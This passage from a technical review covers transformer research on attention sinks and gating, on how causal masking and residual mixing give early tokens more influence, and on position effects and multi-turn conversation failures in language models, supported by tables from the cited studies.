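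The experiments compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens. In the table, the largest activation is an average over the layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One number per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
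| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Fixed, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| One per coordinate, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is strong evidence for the no-op account. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't turn a head off, and the sink stayed almost as strong as before. Perplexity still improved, so removing the sink can't be the only source of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the gate's non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices are two consecutive linear steps, equivalent to a single, more limited one.

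The gate with one number per coordinate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%. This gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number to the ungated model as extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one number per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and achieved most of the improvement.

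The gate also made training more stable. In one setting, a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to train at a high learning rate without a gate but trained normally with one. When models of this size trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate helped less, lowering perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13.

The largest difference appeared in long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained the models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales rotary encoding. The table gives scores on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

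| Text length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, with YaRN | Gated, with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did little visible harm within the trained length. After the extension, the ordinary model's score at that length fell by more than half. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this model's sinks depended on the original rotary encoding and couldn't adjust to the rescaled one. They don't test this directly, and the gate affects more than just the sink.

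### Suppressing sinks and massive activations separately

Qiu's most effective gates reduced both the sink and the massive activations. Sun and colleagues show that a model can have either one without the other. They varied the design and training of their 7-billion-parameter model and measured the perplexity of each version.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
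| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate with one number per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with one number per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

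Extra normalisation removes most of the massive activations but not the sinks. Restricting the training loss to later positions had the opposite effect, with far fewer heads having a sink while the largest activation grew tenfold. Perplexity barely changed in any of these models, but it was the only measure of quality, so these tests can't rule out differences in specific abilities.

The gates behaved much as they did in Qiu's experiments. A gate that depended on the current state of the text removed most of the sinks, but a fixed gate did not. A gate computed only from the token's embedding left 31% of heads with a sink. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink works as a makeshift gate, letting a head reduce its output in response to the text when ordinary softmax gives it no other way to do so.

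It is harder to explain why Sun and colleagues found few sinks in a softmax model trained only to predict from long contexts. They found that heads with a sink otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens, and argue that the sink lets such heads ignore distant text when it doesn't help with the prediction. They think this need is greatest when training includes predictions from short contexts. Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account instead predicts stronger sinks in longer contexts. The experiments differed in that Barbero and colleagues varied the length of the texts, while Sun and colleagues varied which positions counted in the loss. Still, if the main purpose of sinks is to prevent over-mixing, Sun and colleagues' model should have had strong ones.

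### Helping the sink form

If sinks were only a defect of softmax, strengthening them should not help a model. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng and colleagues tried two ways of making sinks easier to form, both based on their account of how the network marks its first position.

One method leaves out the training loss at the BOS token, so that learning to predict how texts begin doesn't interfere with forming the sink. The other method reserves 16 of the 2,048 coordinates of the residual stream for the first position. If *m* is a vector with a 1 in each reserved coordinate and a 0 in all others, every layer applies the rule

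$$h_1 \leftarrow m \odot h_1, \qquad h_t \leftarrow (1-m) \odot h_t \ \text{ for } t > 1$$

The first position then shares no coordinates with any other position, so the network can distinguish it without a massive activation. Neither method adds parameters.

The models have about 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens. The ungated models have extra feed-forward parameters to match the gated model's size. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

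| Learning rate | Ordinary | Gated attention | No loss at BOS | Reserved coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 52.26 | 54.55 | 53.93 | 54.60 |
| 0.0004 | 53.38 | 55.36 | 53.92 | 55.35 |
| 0.0005 | 54.03 | 55.97 | 55.43 | 55.94 |

Reserving coordinates did as well as gated attention, even though the two have opposite effects on the sink. At the middle learning rate, the sink rate was about 68% in the ordinary model, 75% with reserved coordinates and 1% with gated attention. The gated model is a clear exception to Peng and colleagues' conclusion that a higher sink rate goes with better performance. So is the model without a loss at the BOS token, which at this learning rate had a lower sink rate than the ordinary model and a slightly higher score.

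The advantage mostly disappeared with more training. After 100 billion tokens, the ordinary model averaged 61.58, the gated model 61.56, the model without a loss at the BOS token 61.18, and the model with 32 reserved coordinates 61.90. In the last three saved versions, the differences are small and go in both directions, although Peng and colleagues write that their methods consistently outperform the ordinary model at this stage. On a separate test of predicting a passage's last word, however, gated attention and both of their methods beat the ordinary model every time.

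These results disagree somewhat with those of Qiu and colleagues, who still measured a small benefit from gating after 3.5 trillion tokens. The two studies used different models and tests, and gaps of half a point are hard to distinguish from chance in single training runs. In both studies, though, models with very different sink rates performed similarly. In Peng's longer runs, the sink rate was 2% with a gate and over 90% with reserved coordinates, but average scores differed by less than half a point.

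### Heads still need a way to do nothing

A language model can clearly work well without a sink on its first token, but most of the evidence suggests that it needs some other way to let a head add nothing to the residual stream. The sigmoid, the gate and Softpick all provide one. The sink stayed when the gate was fixed or could not close, and it returned to the first token when attending to the extra key was no longer harmless.

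Heads in models without sinks are also inactive much of the time. The average value of Qiu's most effective gate was 0.116, so it removed most of what the heads computed. Zuhri and colleagues found a head in a Softpick model that gave zero weight to every token in one text and attended to a few specific tokens in two others. Guo and colleagues described the same active-dormant pattern in heads with sinks.

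The models that Sun and colleagues trained only on later positions are the main counterexample. They had ordinary softmax and no gate, yet few of their heads had a sink. The heads without one may have kept their outputs small by attending to other tokens with short value vectors, or they may have needed small outputs less often. Perplexity can't show which explanation is correct.

None of these experiments tests whether a model without sinks follows early instructions differently. Perplexity and multiple-choice tests don't involve a system prompt that has to stay in force. RULER is more relevant, because a model that can't find information far back in its context may also lose track of an instruction there, but a model can find an instruction without obeying it. Testing the released gpt-oss models can't settle the question either, because OpenAI trained them to prioritize system messages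 over developer and user messages. Their obedience therefore reflects that training as well as their attention design.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, one with a gate and one without, and teach both to follow system prompts in the same way. Researchers could then count how many of fifty replies in a long conversation followed the opening instruction. The instruction would remain in the context without the sink, but a gate could change how well later positions retrieve it. The RULER scores suggest that any difference would be largest in conversations much longer than the training texts.

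## Why early tokens gain influence as layers accumulate

The causal mask gives the content of early tokens an advantage. From the second layer on, a head that attends to a later token also picks up whatever that token has copied from earlier ones, so each layer gives the start of the text more routes to the output. The first token's large attention weight is a separate advantage, and it can't explain how the content of an opening affects a reply, because in a chat that token's vector is the same in every conversation.

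Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes the mask as a network of one-way links. Information from the first token can reach every position, directly or through other tokens, while information from the last token stays at its own position. Lee says early tokens have a longer "runway" because the model has more opportunities to refine and pass on their information.

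### Four tokens with uniform attention

In a simplified model with no residual stream or other components besides attention, every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. After one layer, the last position in a four-token text holds the plain average of the four tokens, so each contributes 25%.

In the second layer, the last position averages the same four positions again, but all except the first now hold mixtures of tokens. The first token makes up all of the first position, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the new average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or 52%. The third layer repeats the step with the updated mixtures.

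| Layers | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The same result comes from adding up paths, as in Barbero and colleagues' sensitivity bound, with each path weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Over two layers, four paths lead from the first token to the last position, three from the second token, two from the third and one from the fourth. Over *T* layers, the number of paths between two tokens that are *x* positions apart is

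$$\binom{T-1+x}{x}$$

With 32 layers and four tokens, there are 5,984 paths from the first token, 528 from the second, 32 from the third and one from the fourth.

### Adding the residual connection

In a real transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of the old vector survives. We can model this by having each layer replace only a fraction of the vector at each position with the average. The table shows what the vector at the last position is then made of.

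| Fraction replaced per layer | Layers | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |
| 50% | 5 | 59% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| 5% | 32 | 39% | 19% | 13% | 29% |

After two layers that each replace half of the vector, the first and last tokens have more influence than those in the middle. The first token gains influence through its many paths, and the last gains it because each layer keeps half of its vector. A plot of influence by position is therefore U-shaped. Researchers have linked this shape to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models answer less accurately when the relevant information is in the middle of a long text.

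If every layer replaces half of the vector, the U doesn't last, and by the fifth layer the last token has the smallest share. But if each layer replaces only 5%, the U is still there after 32 layers. The shape depends on the total amount of mixing, not just the number of layers.

### What happens with other masks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the drift toward the first token doesn't require uniform attention. They analyse a stack of attention layers with one head each and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They assume that the query and key matrices stay within fixed limits, which means that softmax gives every available token at least some small weight ε. At any position, the share of token *j* then satisfies

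$$\text{share}_j \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where *t* is the number of layers after the first and *C* is a constant below 1. For every token except the first, this limit shrinks toward zero as layers accumulate, so the first token's share approaches 100%. The reason is that the first position never holds anything but the first token, and every other position draws at least ε of its new vector from there in each layer.

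The guarantee is weak for long texts. The 1,000 attention weights at position 1,000 add up to 1, so ε can be at most 0.001. After 100 layers at that rate, the first token's guaranteed share is only about 10%.

A sliding window slows the drift of influence toward early tokens but doesn't stop it. If each position can attend only to itself and the 127 tokens before it, information from the first token takes eight layers to reach position 1,000. Wu and colleagues also analyse a prefix mask, which lets the first few tokens attend to one another in both directions. Under this mask, influence concentrates on the prefix as a whole, and each prefix token keeps a share above some fixed minimum.

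### How distance pushes back

Many position encodings favour nearby tokens, which reduces the influence of early ones. The simplest is ALiBi's decay mask, which subtracts a constant *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. If *m* is 0.5, each extra token of distance reduces the weight by 39%.

Within one layer, the nearest tokens always benefit. Over several layers, however, more distant tokens also have more paths. Wu and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the share of a token *x* positions back is

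$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

Going back one more token multiplies the number of paths by (*t* + *x* + 1)/(*x* + 1) and the decay term by *e*⁻ᵐ. The two effects balance at about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

When *m* is 0.5, the most influential token is about 48 positions back in a 32-layer network and 97 positions back in a 64-layer one. Stronger decay moves the most influential position toward the end of the text, and more layers move it toward the start.

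In Wu and colleagues' analysis, rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect. They consider only the pair of coordinates that rotates most slowly, because earlier research found that trained models rely mainly on slow rotations. This pair turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token. If a query and a key point the same way before rotation, their dot product falls by only 0.5% over 1,000 tokens and by 46% over 10,000. The result requires the query and key to be almost aligned before rotation. If they start at an angle, rotation can bring them closer together as the distance grows, and the head may then favour a distant token.

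### Small networks and their training data

Wu and colleagues tested these results on small attention-only networks followed by a classifier. Each network read eight labeled items and had to give the label of the one that matched a query. In the first experiment, the position of the right answer was random during training. To test for bias, they placed the same item at two positions and compared accuracy when the right answer was at the earlier position with accuracy when it was at the later one.

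Deeper networks were more strongly biased toward earlier positions, whichever position encoding they used. The decay mask reduced this bias more than rotary encoding did, as the theory predicts. But these networks showed no U shape.

The U appeared in a second experiment, in which the right answer during training was always at either the first or the last position. Two-layer networks with a position encoding did well at both ends and worse in the middle. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. No U appeared when the training answers were always at the start, always in the middle or always at the end. Training data can therefore produce a U too, so a U in a trained language model doesn't by itself show that the architecture caused it.

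### An exact formula for untrained networks

An untrained network removes the influence of data. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starts from the fact that random queries and keys have dot products near zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly. This is the four-token model extended to any length. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a long text without residual connections, influence after *H* layers has the density

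$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where 1 would be an even share. The formula makes sense if we trace a path backward from the end of the text. Each layer jumps to a random point before the current one, so the position after *H* jumps is the product of *H* random numbers between 0 and 1. The formula is the density of that product.

According to this formula, the first tenth of a text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two and 60% after three. If the text then grows to ten times its length, the same tokens make up the first hundredth, and their share after three layers falls to 16%. A fixed opening therefore loses influence as a conversation grows, even though early tokens keep their advantage over later ones.

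With residual connections, let α be the fraction that each layer replaces. Chowdhury's formula becomes

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H} p_r\,\rho_r(x) + p_0\,\delta(1-x), \qquad p_r = \binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}$$

Here *r* is the number of layers in which a path goes through attention, *p*ᵣ is the combined weight of all such paths, and ρᵣ is the density given earlier for *r* layers. The δ term is a spike at the last token, contributed by the one path that stays there at every layer.

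Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" whose influence is of order 1/(*H* − 1)!, which for 24 layers is less than one in 10²². But this factor applies only to paths that go through attention in every layer. Paths that go through attention in just one layer aren't reduced by it, and with α at 0.05 they alone give every position about 37% of an even share. In the networks Chowdhury measured, the strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training.

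Those measurements come from Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, run with random weights on texts of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury computed how much the model's output scores would change if each token's embedding changed slightly. The predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing rotary encoding made almost no difference, because a randomly oriented vector is still randomly oriented after a rotation. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use learned position vectors, also showed the U-shaped pattern.

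In the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B, the U shape remained, the gap between the strongest and weakest positions grew to a factor of about 1,000, and sharp spikes appeared. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell at the joins, so the trained model was responding to the content. Chowdhury also trained a new model for 100 steps. Spikes emerged within about 50 steps, and the influence of the middle did not rise. A run this short, with one text per step, can't show what full training would do.

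### A theory for trained networks

Chowdhury's formula uses the same α in every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let it vary. In their model, layer *t* mixes the vectors according to

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where *I* leaves each position unchanged, *A* contains the weights with which positions draw on one another, and λ is the fraction that comes from attention. Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives each token's share of the last position.

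Most of their results depend on one assumption about *A*. For any opening stretch of the text, an earlier position must give it at least as much weight as a later position does. Uniform attention meets this condition, since position 10 gives the first five tokens half of its weight and position 20 gives them a quarter. From this, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three tendencies:

- Adding a layer never reduces the total share of any opening stretch.
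- Lowering λ, which strengthens the residual connection, shifts influence toward recent tokens.
- A position encoding that favours recent tokens also shifts influence toward them.

These tendencies can combine into a U, but don't always. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three tokens in which the last token attends almost entirely to the second, and the second almost entirely to itself. After a moderate amount of mixing, the first, second and third tokens have shares of 2%, 84% and 14%. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) likewise concludes that neither the causal mask nor the residual connection forces a U on its own.

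For networks of unlimited depth, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token takes over completely if the sum of all the λ values grows without limit, while later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite. Wu and colleagues found the same complete takeover in networks without residual connections. A constant λ above zero therefore only delays the takeover. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so in practice the outcome depends on how much mixing those layers add up to.

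### How well the theories match trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three versions of the calculation with the measured influence in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. One version has no residual connection, another sets λ to one half in every layer, and the third estimates λ from the relative sizes of the residual stream and the attention output. The table shows results for five of the models on web texts of 256 tokens. Each score is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length.

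| Model | No residual connection | λ = 1/2 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| MPT-7B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

Across all ten models and three collections of text, the averages were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.09. The first two versions fail because they assign almost all the influence to the first few tokens, whereas most of the measured profiles were shaped like a broad U. At 2,048 tokens, the version with measured λ was still the best for every model, but it beat λ = 1/2 by only 0.02 for MPT-7B and 0.01 for the smaller BLOOM model.

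The result held when the researchers measured influence by setting each token's embedding to zero instead of making small changes. The average distance was 0.10 for the version with measured λ, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for the others. The two ways of measuring influence differed by 0.06.

They also used the theory to predict the effect of multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2, which should weaken or strengthen the mixing, and then tested this in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence would rise or fall at each end of the text in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. It usually overestimated the size of the changes. For Qwen3-8B with a factor of 0.8, for example, it predicted that the last 26 tokens would gain 7.0 percentage points of influence, but they gained 2.3.

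The evidence for an architectural cause is stronger for the ALiBi models, such as Falcon and MPT, than for the models with rotary encoding. For the ALiBi models, the researchers removed the content from *A*, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. They couldn't do this for the rotary models, because the rotation acts on queries and keys that depend on content. Instead, they computed *A* from the trained network's attention and value vectors, averaged over many texts, so the good match for Qwen may partly reflect what the model learned in training.

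Including the value vectors when measuring influence avoids a serious error. Suppose every position gives the BOS token 95% of its attention in each of two layers. Counting paths by attention weight alone would attribute at least 99.75% of the last position's representation to the BOS token. But the sink's value vector is short, so it adds little, and the attention output as a whole is small compared with the residual stream. A strong sink can therefore keep mixing low and preserve the influence of later tokens, as the over-mixing account suggests.

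Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, report results that fit less easily with path counting. They measured how much each input position contributed to next-word predictions through each layer, using short contexts. The preference for recent tokens grew steadily with depth, while the preference for early tokens was slight and weakened. These results don't support the idea that the influence of early tokens keeps growing through a trained model, though they aren't directly comparable with path counting's predictions, which add up the effects of all layers. The profiles hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the words, although function words such as "the" showed a stronger recency effect and content words a stronger primacy effect.

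### What is lost without content

Changing a token in a real model alters both the value vector that heads copy to later positions and the key that affects how much attention later tokens give the token. Chowdhury's formula includes only the change in the value vector. Omitting the change in the key is reasonable for an untrained model, where its effect becomes negligible as the heads get wider, but a trained model uses keys and queries to find relevant content.

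In the four-token example, with half of each vector replaced per layer, the third token had the smallest share after two layers, at 16%. Suppose instead that in the second layer the last position matches strongly with the third position and puts 97% of its attention on it, with 1% on each of the other three. The shares become 15%, 15%, 39% and 32%, so a single match in one layer is enough to give the third token the largest share.

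None of these theories can predict whether a model will use a particular instruction, because they describe the average advantage of a position when nothing in the text stands out. But an instruction usually does stand out, since it is relevant to what the model is writing. Herasimchyk and colleagues also point out that they measured influence, and they leave its connection to task accuracy for later research.

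### Whether this geometry creates attention sinks

Chowdhury calls the build-up of influence at the start of the text the "true origin" of attention sinks. Wu and colleagues make the milder claim that sinks arise naturally from the structure of the mask. Their theory matches some of Gu and colleagues' observations. With a sliding window, the sink forms on the first token of the whole text, and with a prefix mask, it forms on all the prefix tokens.

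Path counting measures influence added up over many layers, whereas a sink is a large attention weight in a single head. In Chowdhury's uniform model, position 1,000 gives the first token 0.1% of its attention in every layer, so no head has a sink, however large the first token's total share of influence becomes. An untrained network therefore gives early tokens this accumulated influence without having sinks, which formed only after 1,000 training steps in Gu and colleagues' models.

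Experiments that replace softmax provide further evidence against the claim. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models kept the causal mask but had almost no sinks. Wu and colleagues attribute a similar finding with ReLU to its ability to set a weight to exactly zero and so cut a path, which softmax can't do. But a sigmoid can't produce an exact zero either, so the requirement that softmax weights add up to 1 is a better explanation than the number of paths.

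Gu and colleagues also moved the sink to the second or third position by placing the same token there in every training text, even though the first position still had the most paths.

Wu and colleagues report sinks in their own small networks, but their measure is lenient. It scores each token by the proportion of positions that place more than 20% of their attention on that token. Their sequences were only 17 tokens long, so even uniform attention would give the first token a score of 24%.

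The causal mask helps explain where sinks form. As Lee notes, every position can attend to the first token, which makes it a convenient sink, but the mask doesn't create the need for one.

### Primacy without attention

Early items can also have an advantage in models that have no attention at all. A state-space model reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. At each step it updates the state according to

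$$h_j = \bar{A}\,h_{j-1} + \bar{B}\,x_j$$

where *x* is the new input and *A* and *B* are matrices. Every step multiplies the older information by *A* again, so we might expect it to fade.

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found the opposite in a model called S4. Each network read a list of 64, 128 or 256 different numbers and then had to classify further numbers as on the list or not. S4 was most accurate for numbers at the start of the list. It showed no recency effect, and it was least accurate for the most recent numbers when tested immediately after the list. An LSTM, an older kind of network that also reads step by step, was equally accurate at all positions.

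The S4 networks had only one state-space layer, so paths through many layers can't explain their primacy effect. The effect also appeared when Morita kept *A* and *B* at their initial settings and let the network learn the step size, which controls how quickly the state changes. During training, the step sizes became concentrated at low values, which preserve old information for longer. This helps explain why the early numbers survived, but Morita has no explanation for why the network remembered recent ones less well. Transformers and Mamba, a newer state-space model, got every answer right, so the task couldn't reveal a primacy effect in them.

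In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave harder recall tasks to Mamba language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Recall was U-shaped, with early and late items remembered better than those in the middle. They traced the primacy effect to a small set of channels that retain early tokens, and confirmed the link by disabling parts of the model. The recency effect came from the gradual decay of older inputs and collapsed when they added distracting items. Because these models were trained on ordinary text, the U shape could partly reflect where people tend to put important information. Morita's lists were random, which rules out that explanation for S4.

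## How openings and first answers shape later answers

Suppose a chatbot guesses early in a conversation that a painting dates from 1870, and still gives that date after the user mentions details that point to the 1890s. The guess may influence the later answer more because it came early in the context. The model may also rely on it because it appears as the model's own reply. Or the guess may be good evidence that any careful reader would take into account.

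Researchers can test whether a text's position affects a model's answers by moving the text. They can test whether a model favours its own replies by attributing one of its answers to someone else or replacing it with neutral text. They can check whether a model updates sensibly by calculating how far the evidence should have changed its answer. All these tests measure what models write, not their attention weights.

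### Moving the same text within a prompt

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document through the list and found that models usually answered best when it came first or last. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points between the first position and the middle. The pattern resembles the U-shaped influence curves of untrained networks, though training data can also produce this shape.

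GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, and the long-context tests that developers now quote mostly vary the length of the input. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares models on a test that hides eight passages in a very long text. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Long inputs were still difficult for models, but these scores don't show whether models used the beginning of a text better than the middle.

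In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed a block of five worked examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. On average, the examples helped most at the start of the system prompt. The next table gives the share of answers that improved in two Llama 3 models.

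| Model and task | Start of system prompt | End of user's message |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, school mathematics | 42% | 11% |
| 3B, questions about a passage | 41% | 26.5% |
| 3B, very short news summaries | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| 3B, longer news summaries | 49% | 1% |
| 70B, school mathematics | 21.5% | 88% |

In the last row, recency beats primacy by a wide margin. The largest Qwen model also did slightly better on science questions with the examples at the end. Larger models generally changed fewer answers when the examples moved, except in mathematics, where nearly every model changed more than 90% of its answers. The size of the effect on accuracy is unclear, because Cobbina and Zhou give its maximum as 6 points in one place, 20 in another and 50 in a third.

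This experiment changes more than the position of the examples. Examples at the end of the user's message come after the question, so the model reads the question before it has seen how to answer. Only control tokens separate the end of the system prompt from the start of the user's message, so a difference between those two placements would mainly reflect which message the examples belong to. Only the comparison within the system prompt keeps both the message and the order of examples and question the same.

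The order of short items can also affect a model's answers. Cobbina and Zhou cite earlier findings that ChatGPT favoured the labels listed first in classification tasks, and that reordering worked examples raised or lowered accuracy by about 15%.

### Splitting one task across several messages

In a conversation, a model also reads its own earlier replies. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions from standard tests into pieces they call shards. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take until he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which shard to reveal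 next.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They also gave each model all the pieces in a single message, as a list, to check whether the rewording had made the task harder. These are GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100:

| Task | Original, one message | List of pieces, one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
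| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. When the pieces came together in a list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The length of the conversation doesn't explain it either, because in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

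Most of the damage was to reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, which they call aptitude, with the 10th. Aptitude fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled. A model's good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of around 30 points.

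Models often proposed a full solution before they had the necessary information. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the exchange and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems on which models guess early may also be harder. But the scoring does not penalize an early mistake. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that a conversation receives the score of its best attempt, which gives models an advantage over the single-message test, where they have one try.

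Later attempts also kept traces of the earlier ones. On three of the four tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, the first attempt was about as long as a single-message answer, and each new attempt was longer. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written in response to a single message. The models apparently added the user's new requirements without removing their own earlier assumptions about the task.

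In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents in each of up to eight messages, and the model updated its summary each time. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message and only 8% each to those from the second and third. Documents from the first message were also cited more than those from the middle. This looks like the pattern reported in *Lost in the Middle*, spread over a conversation, but the model's previous summaries may have contributed to it. The first summary could only cite documents from the first message, and the model could copy those citations from one version to the next.

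Laban and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. After giving the pieces of a task one at a time, the user repeated them all in a final message. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The list was the most recent text in the context both times, so its position can't explain the remaining 14-point gap. The gap must come from the earlier conversation, through either the model's replies or the additional text.

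### Results from newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, down from 39%. In Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The two newest commercial models lost less than GPT-4o, but their scores still fell. Grok scored highest with complete instructions yet lost more than Luna, so a model's score on complete instructions is a poor guide to how well it handles a conversation.

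A different kind of split produced a much smaller loss in a strong model. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) gave models medical questions with the possible answers either all at once or in sequence. Presenting the answers in sequence lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on average, and by 29.4 in Llama 3.1 70B, but by only 2.3 in GPT-5.2. When none of the suggestions was right, the rate at which models kept declining to choose fell by 32.4 points, as later messages overrode their initial refusal to commit.

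These conversations are artificial. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study with a similar set-up, the instructions for the simulated user describe someone "inherently lazy" who volunteers as little as possible. Many real users give more information at the start. Others change their minds halfway through, and Laban expects this would cause larger losses, according to The Decoder.

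Training can remove most of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer when information was split across messages as they would if it came in one message. Each model served as its own teacher, so no stronger model was needed. The trained models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. This is evidence against a purely positional explanation of the loss, since training left the causal mask in place and the information still arrived in separate messages.

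Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do these tasks but misread what the user wants. On this view, an early answer can be a reasonable response to a vague request. A user who asks only when Jay will be ready might want a rough guess, and nothing in the request shows that more numbers are coming. This could explain why models answer too early, but it doesn't explain as well why they keep their old assumptions after the user has supplied the facts.

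### Replacing the model's earlier replies

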